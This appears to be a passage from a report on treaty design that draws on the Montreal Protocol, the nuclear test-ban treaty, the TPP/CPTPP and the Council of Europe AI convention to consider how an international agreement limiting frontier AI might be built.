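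Developing countries received easier terms. Under Article 5, those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year could delay every limit by ten years. Producers in rich countries could also exceed their limits slightly to supply them. But developing countries eventually had to meet the same limits as everyone else. Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which set no emission limits for developing countries.

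### China and India

Neither China nor India joined in 1987. Both used few CFCs but had large populations, and the CFCs in their future refrigerators could have offset much of the rich countries' cuts. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India was planning to expand its production and use of CFCs when it first resisted the treaty. Giving developing countries ten more years to comply did not address the objection that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay to repair it.

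At their 1990 meeting in London, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of switching to other chemicals and equipment. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million and allowed up to $80 million more as further countries joined, mainly for China and India. They also promised to transfer substitute technologies on fair terms. A developing country that did not receive enough help could notify the other parties, who would then have to decide what to do before starting any action against it for non-compliance.

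China acceded in June 1991 and India in June 1992. According to Barrett, rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into the fund by July 2007. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett (2000) argues that the payments only shifted the free-rider problem, from making rich countries cut their own emissions to making them pay for cuts elsewhere.

### Why joining can tip

Barrett modelled the effect of the trade limits in 1997, and a small, similar example shows how they work. Suppose ten equal countries are deciding whether to join a treaty. Joining costs a country 5 units. Each member's cuts give every country, inside or outside the treaty, a benefit of 1 unit. An outsider loses 1 unit in trade for every member.

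Suppose k other countries have joined. A country that also joins receives k + 1 in benefits and pays 5, which leaves it with k − 4. If it stays out, it receives k in benefits but loses k in trade, which leaves it with 0. Joining is therefore better once more than four others have joined. Without the trade loss, a country that stays out keeps its k, so joining would leave it 4 worse off however many others have joined.

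| Others already in (k) | Result of joining | Result of staying out, with trade loss | Result of staying out, without trade loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 9 |

With the trade loss, the ten countries can settle with either none or all of them in the treaty, because no country wants to be the first to join or the first to leave. Each is better off by 5 when all have joined than with no treaty. The trade loss alone does not move them from none to all, but a participation threshold can. If the treaty takes effect only when six countries have ratified it, a government risks nothing by ratifying early, because it has no obligations until the sixth ratifies. All six then gain, and the other four do better by joining than by staying out.

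Barrett and Dannenberg interpret the Montreal Protocol this way in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019). They cite a 2015 study by Wagner, which found that early ratifications led other countries to ratify because of the trade restriction.

The example leaves out the trade that members themselves lose when they stop trading with an outsider. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on a 2016 paper by Barrett, includes this loss in the formula. If each member of the ten-country treaty also loses 1 for every country outside, the net gain from joining becomes 2k − 13. A country then gains by joining only when at least seven others are in, and the safe threshold rises from six members to eight. A coalition of six would do itself more harm than good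 by carrying out its threat, and outsiders could work that out.

Outsiders may also retaliate. William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would put tariffs on imports from non-members. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that his proposal assumes countries agree beforehand not to retaliate, and they doubt that such a promise is credible. In their model, retaliation makes it more likely that linking trade to a common goal achieves nothing.

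They then tested two procedures in a laboratory, with players standing in for countries. One let a single vote link trade to the common goal, and the other required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point. Groups tried linking less often under the majority rule, but they succeeded more often and were better off on balance. This result favours a treaty with a threshold over a few governments imposing tariffs and hoping that others follow.

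### A threshold that gave 44 states a veto

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature on 24 September 1996. It can enter into force only after 44 states, listed by name, ratify it. All 44 took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. They include every state that then had nuclear weapons or seemed close to having them.

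The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, because Russia, China and Britain did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed free to continue. India refused to sign and objected to a clause that put pressure on it to join. It blocked the text in the Geneva disarmament conference, which works by consensus, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly. The text was adopted there, but India could still keep the treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, leaving nine of the 44 ratifications missing.

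The treaty has still had some influence. In the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, only North Korea carried out a nuclear explosion, and the treaty's monitoring network detected its tests. But on-site inspections under the treaty cannot begin until it is in force. The Montreal rule avoided this problem by counting shares of consumption, so the first members could start without China or India and then put pressure on both.

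### How much the trade limits explain

Barrett gives the trade threat much of the credit for the treaty's wide membership. He writes that the threat was credible because the parties feared leakage and would have wanted to restrict trade anyway, so they never had to carry it out. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), a pamphlet for the British think tank Policy Exchange, he adds that the threat and the payments depended on each other. The fund kept poor countries from losing by joining, while the trade limits made them worse off if they stayed out. The payments also made the threat look fair.

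A rival explanation is that ozone was an easy problem. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on its advantages: people could understand the danger (skin cancer), scientists agreed, substitutes were available, and the benefits were so large that some influential states gained even by acting alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that if the United States made the Montreal cuts by itself, it would gain roughly $1.4 trillion, mostly from avoided deaths, at a cost of about $21 billion. In the ten-country example, the United States would be a country that gained more from its own cuts than it paid to join.

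Industry had its own reasons to support the treaty. The firms that made CFCs were best placed to make the replacements, and Barrett observes that the treaty created a market for the replacements as it closed the market for CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, began to support international limits in 1986. Experts from the affected industries later sat on the panel that advised the parties on each new target. Once they identified a substitute, the parties could phase out another chemical, which gave firms a reason to look for the next one. The political scientist Oran Young mentions dissenters who go further and see evidence that countries reduced CFCs voluntarily.

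These explanations fit different countries. Large benefits and cheap substitutes explain the United States well, since it had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before any treaty existed. They explain India less well, because it wanted cheap refrigeration and had far less to gain from preventing skin cancer. India joined about two years after the parties created the fund and six months before they were due to stop exporting CFCs to outsiders, so we can't tell from the timing whether the money or the threat persuaded it. South Korea, a growing exporter of cars and refrigerators, acceded in February 1992, when the ban on products containing CFCs was approaching. The trade limits probably had little to do with starting the treaty, but they probably helped a good deal in getting the remaining countries to join.

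Experience with other treaties suggests caution about using trade limits elsewhere. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, points to similar clauses in the conventions on endangered species and hazardous waste, which differ in design and in how states have applied them. The hazardous waste convention bans members from trading waste with non-members, but lets them make separate deals that allow it. The United States signed the convention in 1990 and has never ratified it, but still trades waste with other rich countries under such a deal.

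### What an AI treaty could withhold

Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to CFCs, and the United States already restricts their export. An AI treaty could also cut outsiders off from chip-making machines, rented computing power and the most capable models. As with Article 4, each further step would be harder to enforce. Members could refuse to buy chips from an outsider, and perhaps bar online services that run on a model trained above the treaty's limit. But they could hardly identify every program, drug design or report made with such a model. The parties to the Montreal Protocol gave up on restricting the equivalent category, goods made with CFCs but not containing them.

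The effect of trade limits in an AI treaty would depend more on which countries stayed out than on which goods were restricted. Montreal's first members already accounted for most of the world's CFC consumption, so outsiders depended on trade with them more than the reverse. If the United States or China stayed out of an AI treaty, many members would depend more on the outsider. Copying Montreal's threshold for taking effect would not help much. Requiring members to hold two thirds of the world's AI computing power would in effect give the United States a veto, since it has far more than a third. Montreal's exemption for outsiders that follow the rules anyway may be more useful, because a US president who could not win the two-thirds Senate vote for ratification could still keep the country's trade by complying.

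AI also lacks some of the conditions that made CFCs easy to phase out. CFC makers could switch to selling a replacement that cooled a refrigerator almost as well, but a firm that stops training larger models may have nothing comparable to sell.

The ten-country example changes a good deal if one developer outside the treaty could undo its protection. Suppose each country receives a benefit of 10 once all ten have joined, and nothing before then. Nine members would bear the treaty's costs without being protected, so careful governments would insist on a threshold of ten, which would give each country a veto, as in the test-ban treaty. The last country would gain by joining even without trade limits, because staying out would leave it exposed to the same danger as everyone else. It would hold out only if it doubted the danger or believed it could control the technology itself, and trade limits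 would then have to outweigh what it expected to gain by staying out.

The ozone parties also had time. Almost four years passed between the Vienna Convention and the protocol's entry into force, about as long as from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to late 2026. The delay was tolerable because the damage built up slowly and instruments could measure it. When the 1987 limits proved too weak, the parties tightened them, and scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Governments have no comparable way to measure the danger from AI, and they might not be able to repair the harm from a few years of weak limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore keeps the two-step pattern but puts the limits in the first step and leaves the conditions for relaxing them to the second. That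 would make the first step harder to agree, since governments could accept the Vienna Convention in 1985 knowing that it required almost nothing of them.

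## The Trans-Pacific Partnership: what became of the first drafter's text

The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) was a trade agreement among twelve countries around the Pacific, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia. It cut tariffs and also set rules on investment, patents, services and government purchasing. The twelve finished negotiating on 5 October 2015 and signed on 4 February 2016. In January 2017 the United States withdrew without having ratified it. On 8 March 2018 the other eleven signed a successor built on the same text, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which entered into force on 30 December 2018.

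The TPP is useful for measuring drafting influence for two reasons. Researchers can compare its wording with that of earlier trade agreements, and its most powerful author, the United States, later withdrew, so the other countries could drop whatever they had accepted only to satisfy it.

New Zealand, Singapore, Chile and Brunei wrote the first text, a smaller agreement they signed in 2005. The United States began negotiating with them in 2008, and Australia, Peru and Vietnam joined the talks later that year. Malaysia joined in 2010, Canada and Mexico in 2012, and Japan in 2013. President Obama defended the final agreement as a way for America, rather than China, to write the rules of trade.

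### How much of the wording was American

Allee and Lugg (2016), in *Who wrote the rules for the Trans-Pacific Partnership?*, compared the final text of the partnership agreement with all 74 trade agreements that its members had signed since 1995. They used a program to find identical runs of about six words or more, long enough to exclude most stock phrases. For each older agreement, they divided the number of matching words by that agreement's total length.

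On average, 44.7 per cent of the text of an earlier US agreement reappears in the TPP. The averages for Australia, Peru and Canada are about 33 per cent, and those for New Zealand, Japan and Mexico lie between 23 and 26 per cent. The ten agreements that match the TPP most closely are all American. The top three are those with Bahrain, Oman and South Korea, and about half the text of each reappears in the TPP. On average, two of the 74 agreements share less than 18 per cent of their text, so common legal phrasing cannot explain the US average.

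These percentages are shares of the older agreements, not of the new treaty. If a 100,000-word US agreement has 45,000 words in common with a new 200,000-word treaty, the method gives 45 per cent, although only 22.5 per cent of the new treaty matches.

The amount of copying varied widely by subject. For some of the 15 chapters that Allee and Lugg compared, the table shows which country's earlier text was copied most.

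| Chapter | Country with the highest average | Share of its earlier chapters found in the TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | United States | 79.9% |
| Financial services | United States | 67.6% |
| General services | United States | 61.6% |
| Telecommunications | United States | 57.6% |
| Intellectual property | United States | 44.7% |
| Government procurement | Peru | 43.7% |
| Environment | Australia | 38.0% |
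| Labour | United States | 32.2% |
| Electronic commerce | Peru | 26.0% |
| Antidumping | United States | 18.7% |

The United States came first in 11 of the 15 chapters and second in the other four. Its wording was most common in investment and services, which had long been priorities for American negotiators.

### What matching words can prove

Copying is normal in trade agreements, including those that no great power dominates. Todd Allee and Manfred Elsig, in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019), compared several hundred trade agreements and found that most took the majority of their wording from a single earlier agreement. At least a hundred took 80 per cent or more. A government with few trade lawyers may reuse a text because doing so takes less work than writing a new one, so matching text is evidence of where the wording came from, but not that any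 party was forced to make concessions.

Some of the TPP's members had also accepted the American wording already. Australia, Chile, Peru and Singapore each had a trade agreement with the United States, so agreeing to the same clauses again was a small concession. The method also favours a country that always uses the same template. US agreements closely resemble one another, so a TPP chapter that matches one of them will match most of the rest. A country that adapts its agreements to each partner will have a lower average match even if it got what it wanted.

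The number of matching words also doesn't measure how important they are. The dispute over how long to protect test data for biologics, medicines made from living cells, was among the hardest of the negotiation, but it affects only a few words. American law protects the data for twelve years, and the United States wanted a similar period in the TPP. It settled for eight years, or five with other measures.

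The study is still good evidence that the United States had more influence than any other member, but weaker evidence that going first is an advantage. New Zealand, Singapore and Chile wrote the 2005 agreement with Brunei, yet their averages are only 26 to 31 per cent. Allee and Lugg attribute the outcome mainly to bargaining power, though they suggest that Japan and Mexico may have scored low because they joined the talks late, after others had settled much of the text.

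### What the eleven kept and what they suspended

The TPP could not take effect without the United States. It required ratification by at least six signatories that together produced 85 per cent of the group's economic output, and the United States alone produced more than half. The other eleven signatories therefore needed a new treaty, but they wrote little new text for it. The Canada Gazette's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2020) explains that the CPTPP incorporates the TPP by reference, except for its provisions on accession, entry into force, withdrawal and authentic texts. Under the new rule on entry into force, ratification by any six members was enough.

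An annex lists 22 changes, usually called the 22 suspended provisions. *CPTPP: Unpacking the Suspended Provisions*, a policy brief, counts 19 of them as suspensions, one as a changed provision and two as clarifications. Half of the 22 come from the chapter on intellectual property.

| Subject | What the eleven suspended |
|---|---|
| Patents and medicines | Wider rules on what can be patented, longer patents to make up for official delays, and protection of test data, including for biologics |
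| Copyright and the internet | A term of 70 years after the author's death, rules against breaking digital locks, and rules on the liability of internet providers |
| Investment | The right of foreign companies to take a government to arbitration over investment contracts and authorisations |
| Services and purchasing | Parts of the rules on express delivery, financial services, telecommunications disputes and government procurement |
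| Drug subsidies | Procedures that public bodies must follow when deciding which medicines to fund |

*Suspended Provisions in the TPP* (2017), a commentary on the list that Japan published, ranks the intellectual property items among the most important. Global Affairs Canada's *Annex II* shows how selective the suspensions were. For example, the eleven remaining countries suspended only one sentence of the provision on express shipments.

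Most of these provisions were American demands that the others had accepted in return for access to the American market. Once that access was gone, they had little reason to keep the provisions. *CPTPP vs TPP*, from New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT), gives the cost of one of them. Pharmac, the agency that buys the country's medicines, would have had to make administrative changes costing NZ$4.5 million at first and NZ$2.2 million a year afterwards, mainly to the benefit of drug companies.

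The suspensions are a better test of influence than the word counts. The investment chapter contained the most American wording, and the eleven kept most of it, which suggests that they found the American template acceptable on investment. They had been making concessions on medicines and copyright, where they suspended provisions. But they may also have kept clauses they disliked, because reopening one chapter would have invited demands to reopen others and because several governments hoped that the United States would return. That hope also led them to suspend provisions instead of deleting them. Seven years later, the CCPA (2024), a Canadian research institute critical of such agreements, was still asking for the suspended patent provisions to be permanently deleted.

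The United States recovered some of its losses by bargaining with one country at a time. Canada extended its copyright term to 70 years in 2022 because a separate agreement with the United States and Mexico required it. Japan gave American beef the same lower tariffs as Australian and Canadian beef under a bilateral deal that took effect in January 2020. An outsider with a large market could get part of what members received without accepting the whole agreement. Observer states also influenced the text of the Council of Europe's AI convention without having to join it.

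### The United Kingdom's terms

The United Kingdom, which had played no part in drafting the CPTPP, was the first outside country to join it. It applied on 1 February 2021, signed its accession protocol on 16 July 2023 and became a party on 15 December 2024. The members had decided in 2019 that an applicant must show how it will comply with the existing rules and must offer a high standard of market access. They admit new members by consensus.

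The negotiations were therefore mostly about how far Britain would open its market to the other members. It agreed, for instance, to remove its tariffs on Malaysian palm oil, but kept its ban on hormone-treated beef. It also signed side letters with Australia and New Zealand that prevent British investors from suing either government under the treaty, and their investors from suing Britain. The common rules, including the American wording on investment and services, stayed essentially the same, and the suspended provisions stayed suspended.

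China applied to join in September 2021. If the members ever admit it on similar terms, it will have to accept rules on state-owned companies and data flows that the United States had promoted partly with China in mind. An early drafter's influence can therefore outlast its membership, provided that existing members hold newcomers to the text.

### Why a good fallback weakens the drafter

Agenda power is political scientists' term for the advantage of choosing the proposal that others must decide on. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published the standard model in 1978. Suppose two states are negotiating how strict a treaty should be, on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete ban). The drafter wants 8 and the other state wants 5. Each prefers whichever outcome is closer to its own number, and the other state can only accept or reject the drafter's text.

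If failed talks would leave strictness at 0, the other state would end up 5 points from what it wants. A treaty at 8 is only 3 points away, so it accepts, and the drafter gets exactly what it wanted. But if existing national laws would provide a strictness of 4, the other state would be only 1 point from its goal even without a treaty. It would accept nothing above 6, so 6 is the drafter's best proposal.

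| Strictness without a deal | Strictest text the other state accepts | Result if it must take or leave the text | Result if it can rewrite the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the last column, the other state can change the number, and the drafter must then accept or reject the result. The drafter no longer has any agenda power and accepts 5, because 5 is no further from 8 than the outcome without a deal. Real negotiations usually fall between the last two columns, since delegations can propose amendments but cannot impose them. Even the identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in 1967 went through months of amendment.

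The model helps explain why the Montreal Protocol's trade limits mattered for bargaining as well as enforcement. They made staying outside the treaty worse, so members could ask more of a holdout. In 1946 the Soviet Union's alternative to agreement was to build its own bomb, and no American draft could take that away. A state with its own frontier AI developers has a similar alternative, while a state that rents AI systems from abroad has a weaker one. A draft from Washington would therefore probably put more pressure on small importers of AI than on China.

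The TPP fits the model only loosely. Canada, Australia and Peru already had free trade agreements with the United States, so they had better fallbacks than most, and their averages are the highest after the American one. But Mexico had the same fallback and came last of the ten members for which Allee and Lugg list detailed figures. The model's single scale also cannot represent a treaty of 30 chapters, in which a government may give way on patents to gain something on farm exports.

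### First offers in the laboratory

Going first may also give a negotiator an advantage because an opening number can act as an anchor, pulling the other side's estimates towards it. In *First offers as anchors*, Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) tested this in three experiments with people playing buyers and sellers, in settings such as the sale of a pharmaceutical plant. Whichever side made the first offer got the better result, but the advantage largely disappeared when the other side focused on information inconsistent with the anchor.

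The effect sizes below come from *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025), which combined the results of 90 studies. They are in Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Experiment | What the second mover concentrated on | First mover's advantage in the comparison group (g) | Advantage with that focus (g) |
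|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The opponent's alternatives to a deal | 1.25 | 0.28 |
| 2 | The opponent's limit | 1.47 | 0.48 |
| 3 | Their own target | 1.09 | 0.28 |

The figures for the first experiment are for counteroffers and the others for final agreements. All three samples were small, between 32 and 40.

Later results were mixed. When Galinsky and several colleagues repeated the plant sale in Thailand, the first mover again did better, according to Columbia Business School's *surprising secret behind negotiating win*. Across the 28 studies that compared first movers with second movers, Petrowsky and colleagues found an average advantage of 0.42 from going first, which they estimate would benefit about 60 negotiators in 100. However, studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and the methods that corrected for this gave estimates from −0.13 to 0.32. The advantage of going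 first may therefore be small or absent.

The size of the opening offer had a clearer effect than the order of moves. Ambitious first offers led to better terms than moderate ones (g = 1.14), although this estimate also shrank after correction. Ambitious offers also caused more negotiations to fail and left the other side less satisfied, which matters for a treaty that governments must ratify and carry out.

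The average advantage of going first was also smaller when negotiators bargained over several issues, at 0.21 with three or more issues compared with 0.55 with one, though the difference was not statistically significant. Opening offers can also reveal too much. In one small German experiment, self-interested negotiators who went first with an offer that disclosed their priorities did much worse than those who went second (g = −1.58).

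All this is weak evidence about treaties among many states. Of the 374 effects that Petrowsky and colleagues collected, 366 came from written scenarios, laboratories or classrooms, and 357 from one-time encounters. Treaty delegations have months to study a draft, and they arrive with instructions that set their own targets. A similar condition removed most of the advantage in Galinsky and Mussweiler's third experiment. Delegations can also form coalitions, put disputed words in brackets or propose a rival text, and a government that dislikes the result can stay out. A buyer in a price experiment can walk away but has none of the other options.

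Anchoring is most plausible where a treaty contains a single prominent number, such as a limit on training compute. A figure that appears early and often could influence later proposals even if it was chosen almost arbitrarily. Proposed compute thresholds differ so widely that no figure has clearly had this effect so far.

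## The Council of Europe convention: the first binding treaty on AI

The first binding treaty on AI is a framework convention that the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The convention requires governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit how capable a model may become or how much compute a developer may use to train it. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed it, only the EU had ratified it, and it was not yet in force.

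### How the first draft changed

Work on the convention began in 2019, when the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers set up a preparatory committee. In a feasibility study of December 2020, that committee argued for a framework convention of broad principles. It thought that detailed duties would be premature, that states would accept general principles more readily, and that rigid rules might hold back innovation. The preference for wide membership over strict duties therefore predated the drafting.

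A second committee took over in 2022 to negotiate the text. All 46 member states could vote, but the other governments that took part could not. According to the Council of Europe's summary of the convention, there were eleven of these, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Australia.

The first draft dates from June 2022. The committee removed much of the detail in a new draft in July 2023 and completed the text in March 2024. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024.

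| Subject | First drafts, June 2022 to February 2023 | Final text, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Private firms | Same rules as for public bodies | Each state must address the risks from firms, but chooses how |
| People affected by AI | Named rights, such as human review and access to records | General duties on states to provide remedies and safeguards |
| Levels of risk | Several levels, with bans at the top | No levels; measures must fit the severity and probability of harm |
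| AI in government | At first, a legal basis and a prior check that the use was necessary and proportionate | No such requirement |

The committee kept governments' positions secret, so what is known about them comes from leaks to journalists and later interviews. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) drew on seven interviews, including ones with a government negotiator, a European Commission official, a campaigner and a company representative. He concluded that the Commission and the United States had dominated the talks.

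### Private firms

The Commission negotiated for all 27 EU states while those states were still working on the AI Act, the EU's own law on AI. It wanted the treaty to reflect the Act's ideas and could not risk a conflict between the two. Hoxtell reports that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until the member states gave them a mandate in November 2022. Serious bargaining began only the following spring.

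The hardest question was whether the convention would apply to companies, such as a private bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan. The EU wanted an "opt-out" model, under which a state would have to apply the convention to the bank unless the state declared an exemption. Under the "opt-in" model, the convention would cover the bank only if the state chose to extend it.

The United States said from the beginning that it could accept binding duties only on public bodies and companies working for them. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. American negotiators insisted that the United States could sign only a treaty that let each country opt in to covering other private companies. The United Kingdom, Canada and Japan backed them. EU officials replied that leaving companies out would undermine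 the treaty, but many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, cared more about wide participation than an ambitious text.

Article 3 of the convention requires each party to apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen. The official explanatory report says that these other measures may be administrative or even voluntary and need not involve new legislation.

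Hoxtell treats this as a victory for opt-in, while the Council of Europe describes private actors as covered. Both are partly right, because a party cannot ignore its companies altogether but might satisfy the clause with a voluntary code of conduct. Hoxtell also credits the EU with bringing government contractors under the treaty, though by his own account the United States had never objected to that. The EU's clearer gain was that a state must say openly how it will deal with private firms.

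The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces declarations by three signatories on how they will deal with private actors. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, and the EU will do the same through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have made no declaration.

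### National security

The two sides switched positions on national security, with the United States wanting the convention to cover it. American officials reasoned that any government might one day apply to join, and that covering national security would keep out a state such as China if it refused to accept limits on its security services. They also thought democracies should not exempt themselves from the rules on security grounds.

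The EU could not agree to this. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had excluded only military uses, but member states insisted that national security was their own responsibility and had the exemption widened. They then gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the treaty, and the United States eventually gave way.

The final text lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Hoxtell counts that condition as a success for campaigners, who had warned that the exemption could shield abusive surveillance. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research and development, unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

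On both clauses, the side that could cite limits on its authority at home prevailed. American officials had no domestic law that would let them commit companies, and the Commission had no authority over its members' security services. Together, the two exemptions left many of the uses of AI that most worried campaigners outside the treaty.

### The closed drafting group

The 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry could attend the committee's full sessions but not the drafting group, where governments wrote the text. The Commission at first favoured an open process but gave way to the United Kingdom, the United States and some EU members, which wanted confidentiality. Officials told Hoxtell that states meeting alone would work faster and speak more frankly, since leaks had already complicated the talks.

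Campaigners complained that the drafting group's papers were secret, so organisations could not consult their own members about them, and that the committee allowed little time for comment on the drafts it did circulate. Hoxtell thinks the exclusion of civil society groups went against the committee's own terms of reference, which called for their meaningful participation.

Companies had less reason to object, because they could see early on that the treaty would not regulate them directly. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among those that took part, but industry attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. Campaigners stayed and won some changes, notably Article 16, which requires parties to assess the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

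### What a party must do

The convention sets out seven principles for activities involving AI:

- human dignity and individual autonomy
- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- transparency and oversight
- accountability and responsibility
- reliability
- safe innovation

If a city uses AI to decide welfare claims, the convention requires the state to make sure that the city documents the system and gives claimants enough information to challenge both the decision and the use of the system. The state must also ensure that claimants can complain to a competent authority and that the system's risks are assessed repeatedly. The authorities must be able to ban or suspend certain uses.

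Parties have wide discretion over how to do all this. For instance, a state need only "seek to ensure", "as appropriate for the context", that people are told they are dealing with a machine. *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, by the London barristers' chambers Doughty Street, finds that the convention mostly uses the language of encouragement and does not define precise legal rights. The explanatory report also says that the convention creates no new human rights. To make practice more consistent, the Council of Europe offers a voluntary risk assessment method, HUDERIA, which states outside the treaty can also use.

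Compliance will depend largely on national authorities and on a Conference of the Parties. This body of government representatives will review how members carry out the convention, make recommendations and hold public hearings. It is neither a court nor an enforcement agency. The first states to ratify will write its rules of procedure.

The convention would not stop a company from training the most powerful model yet built, but it would apply to a government's use of that model to decide welfare claims.

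### Who has joined

The following list comes from the Dutch Treaty Database as it stood on 23 October 2026.

| Group | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members outside the EU | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | None |
| European Union | Signed on behalf of its 27 members | 15 May 2026 |
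| States outside the Council of Europe | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None |

The Council of Europe's treaty office recorded the EU's ratification in *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). Unofficial counts are sometimes wrong. DataGuidance's *International* (2024) names Australia and Mexico as signatories, though neither has signed. In an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024), Werner reported that the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified the convention and that it would take effect that November. None of the three had ratified it, and it did not take effect.

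The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member state. Four more ratifications are therefore needed, and on the present list the three from member states would have to come from the fifteen in the top row. According to LexBlog, the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the requirement was met. If all four arrived in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

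The convention imposes lighter obligations than the Montreal Protocol, which entered into force less than 16 months after opening for signature, or the NPT, which took 20 months. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio, draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's work to explain the convention's delay. Part of the delay is routine, because governments need parliamentary votes and legal reviews. But governments may also fear that the Conference of the Parties will gradually narrow their freedom to set AI policy while competitors accept no such limits. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is a binding treaty in form but works for now as a signal. States gain some reputation by signing and can put off the burden of complying.

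Norway has not ratified the convention either, although it volunteered on the first day to apply it to private firms. It can hardly be holding back because the duties are too heavy, which supports the explanation that the delay is routine.

### The United States and the states that took no part

The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, and remains a signatory, but signing creates only a limited duty. Hoxtell considers ratification under President Trump highly unlikely. Trump has rescinded the executive order on which American negotiators had based part of their position.

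China, India and Russia took no part in the talks. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia after it invaded Ukraine. Any state can apply to join, but LexBlog notes that admission requires unanimous approval, so one unfriendly government could keep China out. American officials had seen the treaty partly as a way for democracies to agree on the use of AI in their contest with China, which gives China little reason to apply. Staying out also carries no penalty, because the convention, unlike the Montreal Protocol, does not restrict trade with countries that haven't joined.

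The Council of Europe can make voluntary agreements with companies in states that do not ratify the convention. In October 2026 it announced a cooperation agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights in AI (Council of Europe, 2026). Such an agreement with an American firm does not need Senate approval, but the firm must be willing.

### Did being first help?

Writing the first draft gave the drafters little control over the result. The United States had no vote, but the other governments wanted its signature, and it could credibly threaten not to sign. By July 2023 the draft had lost its direct rules on companies and most of the rights it had named.

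Later drafters have not borrowed much from the final text either. Its definition of an AI system matches the AI Act's and follows an earlier OECD definition, so a later text that uses the same words may have taken them from elsewhere. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen welcomed the first signatures by saying the AI Act was "going global", according to Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention*. Proposals to limit frontier AI mostly rely on compute thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues trace the precedents for these to national and EU law, including the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP and the 10^26 FLOP in Biden's executive order. They list the convention among the efforts that many researchers consider insufficient.

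The convention may have more influence on courts, because judges can use its principles when they apply existing human rights law to AI. Hoxtell also points to the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, which gradually attracted members far beyond Europe. But he warns that a strong regional treaty can prompt states that dislike it to start a weaker one at the United Nations, as happened with cybercrime.

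The looser duties seem to have attracted signatures. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the freedom to adapt measures to each country's legal system, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. Uruguay has signed, and Brazil, South Korea and Ghana are among the states that have shown interest in becoming observers.

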